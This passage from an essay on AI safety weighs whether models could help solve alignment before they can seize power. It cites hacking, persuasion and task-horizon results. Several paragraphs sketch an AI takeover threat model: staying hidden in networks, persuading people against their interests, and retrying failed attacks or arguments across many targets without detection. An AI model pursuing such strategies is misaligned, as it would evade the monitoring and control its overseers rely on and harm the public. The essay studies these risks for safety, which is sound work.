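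OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The institute turned off the safeguards that prevent public versions from carrying out such attacks, so the test measured the models' ability, not what an ordinary customer could do with them. The institute thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

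Taking over a country requires much more than entering a network. An intruder would also have to stay hidden, make use of the access and cope with the response when people found out. Still, Ngo's argument depends on models lagging at tasks of this sort, and they plainly don't lag at entering networks.

Evidence on persuasion also counts against the idea that language models are generally weak at dealing with people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) ran experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo reduced that belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Language models can therefore be poor at resisting pressure, as the shopkeepers were, and still be good at changing people's minds.

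In those conversations, though, the facts supported the chatbot's case. An AI seeking power might have to persuade people to act against their own interests, perhaps over months and without alarming anyone, which could be much harder.

### Which gap do the results show?

Models are good at hacking and bad at choosing research projects, the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply better at research than at acting in the world. METR's results suggest a different gap, which Newsroom America describes as between verifiable tasks, where a program can check success automatically, and work where success is harder to measure. Ngo's two categories, research and acting in the world, each include both kinds of task, as a table of the main results shows.

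| | Success is quick and easy to check | Success is slow or hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Bounded software tasks and known alignment failures: often better than skilled people | Choosing safety projects and designing evaluations: worse than experienced researchers |
| **Gaining access or money** | Breaking into Zero Energy: 12 successes in 12 attempts | Running a shop for months: poor results from older models |

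The way companies train models explains much of this pattern. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt immediately, as it can when the task is to write code that passes tests or to break into a network. Nobody can quickly tell whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that this faster improvement may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

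The shops show that "verifiable" can mean either that success is easy to measure or that results come quickly. A shop's profit is easy to measure, but a real shop takes a year to produce one annual result. A simulated year goes by much faster, so companies can train models on simulated shops, but the models will learn to run real ones only as far as the simulation is accurate. Some kinds of political manoeuvring may become trainable in the same way, since AI systems can play the rivals, voters and officials, though they may play them badly.

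The gap may also be temporary. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, though less impressively than on other tasks, so the gap could widen even as models improve on both. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

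Ngo's hope depends on which side of this gap a pivotal task and a takeover each fall on. Both probably need a good deal of judgement. People who want to solve alignment have to decide whether a method that works on today's models will work on stronger ones. An AI that wanted to take over would have to predict how governments would react to unprecedented events. In the earlier threshold model, poor judgement would limit both research ability and takeover ability, so it wouldn't by itself create a window in which a system was useful and safe.

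Ngo still has a good argument, which is that mistakes matter less in research than in an attempt to seize power. If an AI produces ten research proposals and one is excellent, people can use that one and discard the rest. If it makes ten attempts to seize power and the first nine fail, people will probably switch it off long before the tenth. An unreliable system could therefore be valuable for research but harmless if it tried to seize power. OpenAI's researchers already use the good results and discard the rest when they work with agents that fail about half the time on tasks of a few hours.

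But this advantage depends on people being able to recognise the excellent proposal, which is easy for a proof but hard for an alignment method. It also shrinks when an AI can fail and keep trying. A hacker can try many networks without anyone connecting the failures, and an AI can try its arguments on thousands of people until some agree to help. The tests so far suggest that models may get very good at the hacking and persuasion needed for a takeover before they can judge whether an alignment method will work, which is the opposite of the order Ngo hoped for.

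### Safe because they are weak?

None of these tests measures whether a model could carry out a takeover. Zero Energy measures one skill that a takeover might use, and experiments on persuasion measure another, but nobody knows how well a model could combine such skills over months against people trying to stop it. A model that failed a test might have passed with better tools or more computing power. METR's time horizons cover only public models, and companies may have stronger ones they haven't released.

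AI already speeds up research at the companies that build it, and no model has yet caused a catastrophe on its own initiative. This slightly supports Ngo's view, although it doesn't show whether the models lack the ability or the motive to cause one. They also haven't solved alignment, so they may be too weak either to solve it or to cause a catastrophe.

It is also hard to confirm that a model is weak. The AI Security Institute designed Zero Energy and still misjudged how soon a model would get through it. If a model became able to do serious damage, its developers would have to rely on monitoring and on the model's motives to prevent it, perhaps before they knew the model had that ability.
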